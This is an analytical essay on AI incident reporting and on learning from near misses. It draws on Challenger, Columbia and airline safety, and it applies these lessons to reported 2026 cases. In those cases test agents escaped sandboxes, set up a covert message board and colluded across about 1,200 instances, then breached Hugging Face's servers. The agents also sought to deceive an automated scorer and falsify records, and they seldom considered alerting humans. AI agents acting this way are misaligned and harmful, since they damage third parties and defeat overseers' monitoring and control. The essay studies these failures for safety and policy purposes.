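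Some incidents remain unknown because a company keeps quiet about them. In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had stayed quiet for weeks.

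Under the framework OpenAI published later that month, any employee can flag a suspected case. The company promises to report simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, will take longer. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI still decides whether to disclose a case.

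In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't mean that nothing had happened there. If companies would disclose such an escape only 20% of the time, silence is 1.25 times (1 divided by 0.8) as likely from a company that had no escape as from one that did. That is hardly any evidence of a clean record, and the ratio would be closer to 1 for a company that has never searched its transcripts.

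### What the reporting rules leave out

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that incident reports can help people find out whether safeguards work and help insurers estimate risks. Its definition of an incident includes near misses, but most laws define the term more narrowly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They don't have to tell the public. An incident mostly has to involve harm to count, so an agent could break into another company and copy its data without the developer having to report it, provided nobody was hurt and the agent didn't deceive the developer.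 State officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold.

KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the wording that Sidhu and colleagues quote excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. This difference could matter in a future case if a model deceived its developer during a test of something else.

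New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, has the same gaps as California's law because lawmakers adopted California's definition. An earlier version had set the threshold at death or serious injury for 100 people, or a billion dollars of damage. Matias and Zhang object that the Act also covers models based on the money and computing power needed to train them, which leaves out cheaper models and the agents people build with them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that changed its strategy as it spread. Developers often can't see what people do with models that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang would therefore extend reporting to the other companies in the supply chain, and judge risk by how independently a system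 acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody in the EU system has a mandate to combine these reports with those on other AI systems or to publish them. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons by developers across the industry.

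In October, after Anthropic reported the visa applications, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues report that the task force did not explain how it would enforce this or what penalties companies would face. Its statement also doesn't define "incident". A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process.

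The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a much more precise document. According to Hoefer, it defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Under these definitions, an agent that left its sandbox and did nothing else could count as an incident or a near miss.

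The agencies ask developers to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting. They also provide channels for sharing reports. They exclude cases where an attacker's instructions were the primary cause, which keeps an agent's own misbehaviour separate from ordinary hacking. But these practices are voluntary and cover only training and evaluation. A company could ignore the near-miss definition and still claim to have met the White House's requirement to disclose incidents.

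### Proposals, and what they would cost

The table pairs each of GovAI's seven recommendations to policymakers with a problem from 2026 that it might have helped with. GovAI did not make these pairings.

| GovAI's recommendation | Problem from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Escapes that hurt nobody, which California's law mostly leaves out |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Anthropic's four break-ins, all of which happened during tests |
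| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Anthropic's first account of the break-ins, which it had to revise |
| Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator | The false police tip, in which the model left the contact fields blank |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The January break-in, which Anthropic could study only because it still had the transcripts |
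| Test safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly | The wiki posts, about which OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | The open internet connection, a fault that other developers could look for in their own tests |

The recommendation on data may be the most urgent, because nobody can record the evidence later. In a September letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to steps by the company that could make it harder to detect abuse and to repeat such investigations. Blumenthal wants a law requiring independent audits.

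METR has made the most detailed case for independent investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have outside researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the worst ones. The investigators would ask which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular parts of the agent's training and judge whether the company's planned fix would address that cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

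Anthropic's experience supports METR on two points. Its staff found the January break-in because they were preparing files for an outside reviewer, who had not yet looked at anything. Anthropic also had to re-run its newest model to learn that the model may have stopped by luck, and an investigator with only the written report couldn't have done that. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

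METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and companies have tens of thousands of incidents to consider. It therefore proposes full investigations only for the most serious incidents, with quicker preliminary ones to establish the basic facts. But somebody has to decide which incidents are serious, and Anthropic's July account shows how easily a company can misjudge its own. Investigating some incidents at random would help to catch such mistakes only if they were common. If investigators picked 300 out of 30,000 incidents at random and found nothing serious, the rule of three would still allow for up to 300 serious ones among the rest. A company therefore needs a good way to rank incidents by seriousness as well as a random sample.

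A second objection is that reporting requirements could make companies less candid. Hoefer explains that a good report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a vague report, or advise against writing a candid one. The incident would then go unrecorded, which is worse than going undisclosed because the company's own engineers can't learn from it either.

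Safe harbours are the usual way to encourage companies to report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and imposing legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. If the protection covered the incident as well as the report, a company whose agent had destroyed another firm's records could avoid paying for the damage by reporting promptly. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the report in court but still let them prove the damage in other ways. That would preserve the victims' rights but do less to reassure companies' lawyers.

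Reporting deadlines can discourage companies from looking for incidents. Philadelphia's police criticised the delay of roughly two months before Anthropic detected and reported the false tip, and the White House has said it won't tolerate "delayed notification". If the authorities measure the delay from the incident itself, a company that searches its old transcripts risks punishment for whatever it finds. If they measure it from discovery, as California does, a company can avoid having to report by never searching. Lawmakers could deal with both problems by requiring developers to search their transcripts regularly and starting the deadline when a search finds something.

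## Avoiding the common misreadings of near misses

A company can find all its close calls, report them promptly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In experiments, people who know that an event ended harmlessly tend to be too easily reassured by it.

### How the ending changes the judgment

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded in one version, nearly failed in another and failed in the third. In the near miss, only chance prevented a failure. Participants still rated that manager similarly to the one whose mission succeeded, and significantly differently from the one whose mission failed. An organisation that judges managers this way will reward or blame them for their luck, and those who were lucky will have no reason to change anything.

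A second set of studies tested how people act on near-miss information. According to materials that Dillon and Tinsley published with the paper, students ran a simulated mission day by day and could look up estimates of damage to their vehicle's wheels. In one experiment, both groups saw the same data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

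Feeling safer after a near miss could have been reasonable, since a harmless ending sometimes should lower the estimated chance that the next event ends badly. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggests that people felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely. Someone who still puts the chance of a broken wheel at 10% but has stopped worrying about it hasn't learned anything from the evidence. Anyone who wants to relax a precaution after a close call can check for this by comparing the probability of disaster they would have given before it with the one they would give now. If the two are the same, the close call is no reason to relax.

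How a near miss is described also affects the risks people take afterward. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks than people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened, who took more precautions. The pattern held for people with different levels of expertise in the hazard.

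The same near miss can be accurately described as a survival or as a lucky escape. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a house that survived a mudslide because of where some trees happened to grow. The owner can remember that the house survived, or that only the trees saved it.

However, describing a near miss in alarming terms seems to have a limited effect. Sandman (2014), a consultant on risk communication, reads this research as showing that such a description only brings people back to the caution they would have had without hearing about a near miss. That is about right when people already have a good estimate of the current danger, because an old near miss shouldn't change it. But a company that believed near misses were rare and then has one should become more worried than before, and a vivid description may not be enough to achieve that.

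Airlines show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed American data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* (Georgetown University McDonough School of Business) explains that airlines learned from events in categories already known to have caused accidents. This is a problem for AI companies, whose most important close calls may belong to categories that have not yet caused any accidents.

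The same account describes one month of surveillance at four airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had the most such cases, with 21, and Memphis the fewest, with five. But Atlanta also had far more traffic, and per 100,000 interactions between aircraft, it had about eight cases while Memphis had about 30. The researchers ask whether Atlanta's controllers are running a greater risk or are better at keeping aircraft close together safely. Answering that would require examining how the aircraft avoided each other, which even the corrected figures don't show.

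### How damaged seals became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. According to *Physics Today*, two NASA engineers had urged a redesign of the joints in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flew. On several flights before the accident, gas eroded the O-rings or blew past them, but each of those flights landed safely.

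Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, describes in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* how officials used those safe returns as evidence that they could fly with the same fault again. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of its radius deep. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

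Feynman thought this misused the term "safety factor." If a new bridge carries its expected load but a beam cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all. The uncracked two thirds don't give the bridge a safety factor of three. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

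NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements used to fit it were double the predicted value and others were half. How much protection a factor of three gives depends on that scatter. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If erosion reaches double the prediction about one time in six, it will reach triple the prediction about one time in 18. If it reaches double only one time in 44, it will reach triple about one time in 1,300. Officials could not tell from the surviving ring which case was closer to the truth.

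The shuttle's safe landings were weak evidence as well. Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Before Challenger was lost, 24 flights had ended safely. The chance of that was about 79% on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on the managers', so the record favoured the managers' estimate by a ratio of only 1.27 to 1. The loss of the 25th flight then favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1.

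Feynman points out that if the risk isn't tiny, troubles and near failures should appear within a reasonable number of flights, and they had appeared before the 25th. The damaged seals were therefore better evidence of the risk than the safe landings were, and NASA had records of both.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger believing it was a case of misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the commission's report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers", but the archives showed people who consistently followed NASA's procedures. Vaughan called what happened the "normalization of deviance", in which people keep accepting departures from what they originally expected until those departures seem normal.

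Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three patterns in the information that made damage to the shuttle easier to misread. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because an unusually bad result seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became so routine that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

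Each decision to fly also became the precedent for the next one. Suppose a company's reviewers accept any incident that is no more than 20% worse than the worst they have already accepted. No single decision looks reckless, but after ten increases of 20% they will accept an incident about six times as bad as the first. They would notice this only if they compared the latest incident with the original standard.

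Feynman compared flying with damaged seals to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan writes that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. The two accounts are compatible, since Feynman was criticising the inference from past flights and Vaughan was explaining how honest people came to make it. If Vaughan is right, replacing reckless managers won't prevent the next accident.

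NASA did transfer or retire the managers responsible for the flawed decisions, and it changed many of its procedures. In 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, after foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and struck the wing. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it."

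Vaughan adds that the successful missions after Challenger helped justify cutting NASA's safety staff again. Some of those missions had flown when NASA had more safety staff, so the clean record couldn't show that fewer would be enough. An AI company that drops a monitor after a year without a catastrophe makes the same mistake, unless it knows that the monitor didn't prevent one.

### Whether the AI industry is repeating this

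The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks that AI companies are normalising deviance in the same way. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, applies Vaughan's term to a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. Rehberger argues that these models are unreliable and can become hostile when an attacker hides instructions in something they read (prompt injection), yet companies let them take consequential actions. Most of the time this goes well, so the companies relax their checks or drop human oversight altogether. He says that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*).

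If nobody has seriously attacked a product, its record would be clean whether its defences were strong or useless. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the record is no evidence about the defences. Even a record that is evidence about ordinary mistakes can mislead when use grows. Someone who checks 1,000 of an agent's actions and finds none dangerous can say with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous actions is below about 0.3%. If the agent then takes 10,000 unsupervised actions a day, up to about 30 of them could still be dangerous.

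It is harder to show that the industry as a whole is behaving like NASA. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* makes the related claim that repeated satisfactory use can increase people's reliance on AI faster than independent checks would justify, but it offers this as a perspective and doesn't measure how often it happens. Several of the incidents in 2026 were serious, but not all of them fit Vaughan's pattern. NASA's engineers knew about the erosion and accepted it, whereas Anthropic failed to detect that its models had broken into other organisations.

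It would count against Rehberger's diagnosis if a company had removed a human check only after deliberate attacks had failed, or after a new safeguard had done better than the human in drills. It would also count against it if a company had kept its original limits and stopped work when a model crossed them, or had tightened its controls after a harmless incident, including somebody else's. Anthropic's search of its old test runs after the Hugging Face breach is an example of the last kind, but it is weaker evidence because the breach was very conspicuous, and even the airlines learned from conspicuous events.

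The most useful evidence would be how a company's own decisions changed over time. Of the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation, many are presumably of the same type. If a company stopped a test after the first escape of a given kind but not after the twentieth, it should be able to say what it learned in between. If its only answer is that the first nineteen did no harm, Rehberger has a good case.

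### Treating every anomaly as a disaster averted

People who have read about Challenger can make the opposite mistake and treat every anomaly as an averted disaster. Vaughan notes that the shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission. NASA stopped flying to repair problems that seemed clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it could not have stopped for every anomaly. The O-rings stand out partly because we know they later caused the accident.

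After an accident, investigators look for earlier near misses and almost always find some, but nobody catalogues the near misses that weren't followed by an accident, a problem Sandman calls hindsight bias. If a tank explodes, it matters whether it had more near misses than the tanks that didn't explode.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 tanks and ten explode. Eight of those ten had had a near miss, but so had 600 of the 990 that never exploded. A tank with a near miss therefore had a 1.3% chance of exploding, compared with 0.5% for a tank without one. The near misses were a real warning, since tanks that had one were about two and a half times as likely to explode, but 600 of those 608 tanks never did. Whether the firm should have emptied all 608 depends on what that would have cost and how many people an explosion could kill.

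Another mistake is to think that an accident is "overdue" after many close calls. Ten escapes from a sandbox are a good reason to expect more. But if each escape has a known 1% chance of ending in a catastrophe, the eleventh is no more likely to end in one than the first was.

Sandman also explains sympathetically why events that alarm safety professionals reassure workers. The professionals believe they know roughly how many near misses there are for each accident, so they take more near misses to mean more accidents. Most workers don't know this ratio. When a tank has "almost exploded" hundreds of times and never has, they reasonably infer that such events seldom lead to explosions. The two engineers who started with the same overall risk of catastrophe, but were sure of different parts of it, disagreed in the same way. Evidence about the ratio might settle the disagreement, but a more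 frightening description of the latest event wouldn't.

Sandman advises safety professionals to emphasise that a near miss shows how vulnerable people are, and to play down how well they coped. That may help persuade a complacent workforce. But a company investigating its own close call needs an accurate account of both the vulnerability and how well people coped, or it may abandon a safeguard that worked.

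Managers sometimes worry that false alarms will make people ignore the next warning. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to leave. But one false alarm is very different from one every week, and a company that halts all its tests for every anomaly will soon face pressure to stop doing so.

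### Writing the stopping rule before the event

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, that will halt a test or a release. Most of the evidence for writing one early comes from histories of organisations that changed their standards late. Feynman's account of the shuttle's main engines is one of the clearest of these histories.

NASA seems to have started with a Federal Aviation Administration rule. Before certifying an engine for a given running time, engineers had to run two sample engines for twice that time without a failure, and a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. Cracks then appeared in the blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, which removed the factor-of-two safety margin.

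When people objected, officials said the new limit was cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900. But two other turbines that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, officials argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

Feynman accepted that the last argument might be correct, because cracks might always grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. But NASA adopted each new standard after the engines had failed the old one, while it was under pressure to keep flying. Challenger would have finished its last flight with an engine very close to the limit.

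In the hours before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, proposed a temperature limit of 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. Because the engineers proposed the limit so late, keeping to it meant delaying a widely watched flight. If everyone had agreed on the limit months earlier, the people who wanted an exception would have had to justify it.

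A rule can also be too strict. Suppose an AI company runs 100 tests in a sandbox. An agent escapes in 1% of runs if the sandbox works as designed and in 5% if it has a serious fault. The company must decide how many escapes will make it stop.

| Escapes that trigger a halt | Chance of a needless halt if the sandbox is sound | Chance of a halt if it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% |
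| 5 | 0.3% | 56% |

Any of these could be sensible, depending on what the company would lose by halting and what an escaped agent could do. But suppose the company chooses three, then decides at the third escape that five would be more realistic. If it would always do this, its real rule was five from the start, and its chance of stopping a faulty series of tests is 56%, not the 88% it assumed.

NASA had a written rule and reinterpreted it, so writing a rule down isn't enough. The rule should also define the words that people will later want to redefine, such as "escape" and "failure". It should name somebody outside the project who can change it, and any looser version should apply only to later tests. A company needs a separate rule for events so serious that it should stop at the first one, such as an agent reaching another firm's systems.

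### Judging decisions and protecting the people who report them

The lucky manager in Dillon and Tinsley's first study deserved the same rating as the unlucky one. To judge a decision fairly, reviewers have to ask what the person knew, or could easily have found out, when they made it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from past disasters to AI and say we should generally assume people acted in good faith on the information they had.

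Some safety decisions can be criticised without knowing how they turned out. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem for the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The two versions differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. A series of fatal crashes followed. A reviewer could have criticised Boeing's argument before any aircraft crashed, because the differences already existed. At an AI company, an engineer who estimates the danger from old logs without knowing the outcome can judge the decisions in the same way.

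Some evidence suggests that organisations can get better at recognising near misses. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* used a database of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions, which according to BYU News covered 1989 to 2010. NASA's staff reported more near misses when its leaders put more emphasis on safety and when the project was more important. Laboratory experiments confirmed that each factor made people more likely to tell a near miss from a success. The experiments matter because the mission data alone couldn't rule out that something else had changed at NASA in the same years.

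People also need to be able to report near misses without ruining their careers. In the United States, pilots can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. *Near-misses are an opportunity to improve patient safety* (Van Spall, Kassam and Tollefson, 2015) recommends that hospitals learn from aviation, because many of their near misses go unused when staff don't report them and there is no clear definition of what counts as one.

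Legal protection may not be enough to get junior staff to speak up. *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them* describes a survey of 78 radiation oncology workers in which senior employees felt far more comfortable speaking up than junior ones. At an AI company, the person who first sees a strange transcript may well be junior.

The evidence that reporting near misses prevents accidents is weaker than the popularity of reporting suggests. Demich, Haas and McGuire note in *The use of workers’ near-miss reports to improve organizational management* that most companies require near-miss reports but that the reports' value in reducing risk is unclear. American airlines have gathered huge amounts of safety data since the late 1990s, yet Madsen and colleagues found that the airlines learned only from the more frightening near misses.

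Better reporting wouldn't have saved Challenger or Columbia. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring and foam problems. The project engineers had judged both acceptable, and the officials above them relied on their analysis. NASA's internal safety office depended on the agency for its money and authority, and couldn't run its own tests to challenge the engineers' judgment. After Columbia, the investigators recommended a technical authority with separate funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. An AI company's safety team would need the same independence and enough computing power to rerun the tests itself.

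## Applying the steps to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Warning signs had appeared in May and June, and some of OpenAI's staff had seen them.

### From the first notes to the breach

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, many of which it meant to have no internet access. But the agents could fetch software from a company server that did. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't open, though OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the software server, and left a file there. On 12 May, an agent with a similar problem left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file it needed. More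 agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet.

Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board, as well as some of the forbidden internet access, but the training runs continued.

On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the software server during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without its usual filters against hacking to find out what the models could do. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move around the network. They advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

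By 4 July, the agents had put so much traffic through the server that it broke down. Security staff found the agents' administrator account, took the server offline, closed the route they had discovered and rebuilt the server. The rebuild also erased the messages. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July.

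A day later, agents had reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July, although each was supposed to be working alone. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

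The attack began with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. On 11 July, agents got into the company's systems, and within 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran commands on 41 production servers, took keys to Hugging Face's cloud and messaging systems, copied private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also placed some of the private data in public datasets. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customers' data.

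Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm on OpenAI's network led its staff to agents that had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. On 20 July, the staff connected those agents with the break-in at Hugging Face.

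### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data they reviewed came from the last week. They agreed not to assess the safeguards, the extent of the security damage or OpenAI's planned repairs. They also left open whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

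OpenAI could remove any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, except a basic description of its scope and terms. A commenter on LessWrong, where the report was also posted, argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI had this power and controlled future access. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

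The objection is a good reason not to treat the report as a full audit. But the report includes much that embarrasses OpenAI, such as the scale of the attack and the agents' attempts to falsify their records. Its narrow scope seems a bigger limitation than the redactions, because the investigators couldn't examine the six days after 13 July, when agents were breaking further into OpenAI's network.

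### Whether the harmless part of the ending counts

For Hugging Face, the breach was a harmful incident rather than a near miss, because intruders took its data. It was a close call only relative to a worse outcome, such as agents destroying customers' data or copying their own model to computers that OpenAI didn't control. Anyone who cites it as a close call should say which worse outcome they mean.

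With that settled, survival causes no special difficulty. Like the bystander at the firing squad, people would have been around to report the worse outcome, so they can use the actual outcome as evidence.

On its own, though, the fact that nothing worse happened is weak evidence that OpenAI's safeguards work, because an intrusion like this could easily have stopped short of catastrophe even if they were useless. We know much more about the intrusion than how it ended, and most of what we know about the safeguards counts against them.

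### What the signals in May and June should have done

Suppose somebody at OpenAI had been 90% sure in early May that the company's controls on its agents were sound. In this example, agents defeat sound controls in 2% of months and weak ones in 50%. Reaching the internet in May should then have lowered that person's confidence to about 26%, and taking over the server in June should have lowered it to about 1%. (This counts the two months as separate evidence, which seems fair because the agents exploited different faults.)

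The repairs in early July were a limited reason for renewed confidence. The agents had already found two different faults in the same server, so it probably had others. Closing the known routes would have been enough only if agents had stopped looking for new ones.

Perhaps nobody at OpenAI had all the information needed for this calculation. One team saw the messages and internet access in May, the staff on call saw the June activity, and the leaders who managed the July outage didn't know what the message board meant. As with the two nuclear plant generators that were out of service at the same time, somebody has to compare the reports. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

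It would be unfair to judge the staff on call by what happened two weeks later, because they had no particular reason to expect an attack on another company and the activity they saw had so far done little damage. But they knew that agents that were supposed to be isolated in a hacking test were exchanging messages and moving through the network. A stopping rule written before the test could have required staff to halt it on that evidence alone. One decision to continue doesn't establish that OpenAI had normalised deviance, but the May and June signals together make it a reasonable suspicion.

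The missed signals may also have made the later breach more likely. OpenAI reports that the research agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the earlier board existed. During a training run that contributed to their model, agents cheated and probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and sometimes earned rewards for it. A model can learn from an escape that nobody corrects, whereas overlooking a volcanic eruption doesn't make later ones more likely. If training rewards escaping, estimates that assume a constant rate of escapes will therefore be too low.

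### What failed and what held

Most of the safeguards that people would have relied on either failed or were missing from these tests.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Agents got past it in May and again in July |
| Separation between agents | About 1,200 agents communicated in July |
| Repairs to the software server | Agents found another route within two days |
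| OpenAI's network alarms | They led to investigations on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but nobody connected OpenAI's agents with the attack while it was under way |
| Monitors that read agents' reasoning | OpenAI wasn't running them on these tests |
| Filters and instructions used in OpenAI's products | OpenAI had left them out of these tests |
| Hugging Face's defences | They let the agents in, but the company detected the intrusion and shut them out |

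The alarm on 27 June worked, and so did the first part of the investigation. The next safeguard, the decision about how to respond, failed because the staff who answered the alarm let the run continue. A better detector wouldn't have helped if they had made the same decision.

OpenAI says that the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the team would have had time to stop the attack. But suppose the monitors have a 95% chance of raising the alarm, and the team has a 50% chance of stopping the run after an alarm. Together they would prevent only about 48% of such attacks, and improving the team's response would help far more than improving the monitors.

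The monitors' test was also easier than catching a future incident will be, because OpenAI already knew what the July attack looked like and used that knowledge to improve the monitors for its review of old runs. Anthropic's new monitors, which are broadly similar, would have missed Anthropic's most worrying incident.

Another encouraging result from OpenAI is that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. Applying that factor to the 700 agents in the attack would leave about seven. Seven agents would probably have achieved much less than the 700, which pooled their discoveries. But if each agent acts independently, the chance that at least one attacks is still about 99.9%, and it took only one agent to find and share the exposed credentials.

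Companies will also keep running some tests without these protections, because they need to know the full extent of a model's abilities. In those tests, the sandbox, the monitors and the people who answer the alarms have to be good enough on their own.

### Why the agents didn't do more damage

Hugging Face deserves some of the credit, since it detected the intrusion and revoked the agents' access. But the agents had administrator-level access for more than a day before that, so Hugging Face's defences can't explain why they did nothing worse in that time.

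Their aim explains much more. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden data. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject calculated answers, so they looked for a way to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually check how they had got the answer, so they could have passed by submitting it.

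So the agents had the access to do great damage but were looking for something quite specific. This is only partly reassuring, because their aim came from the test, and agents with another task might have a use for a company's money, customer records or computing power. The agents also didn't reliably hold back on ethical grounds. Some refused to take part and wrote that the attack was clearly unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the investigators found between three and six cases of agents briefly considering whether to alert a human, and none did.

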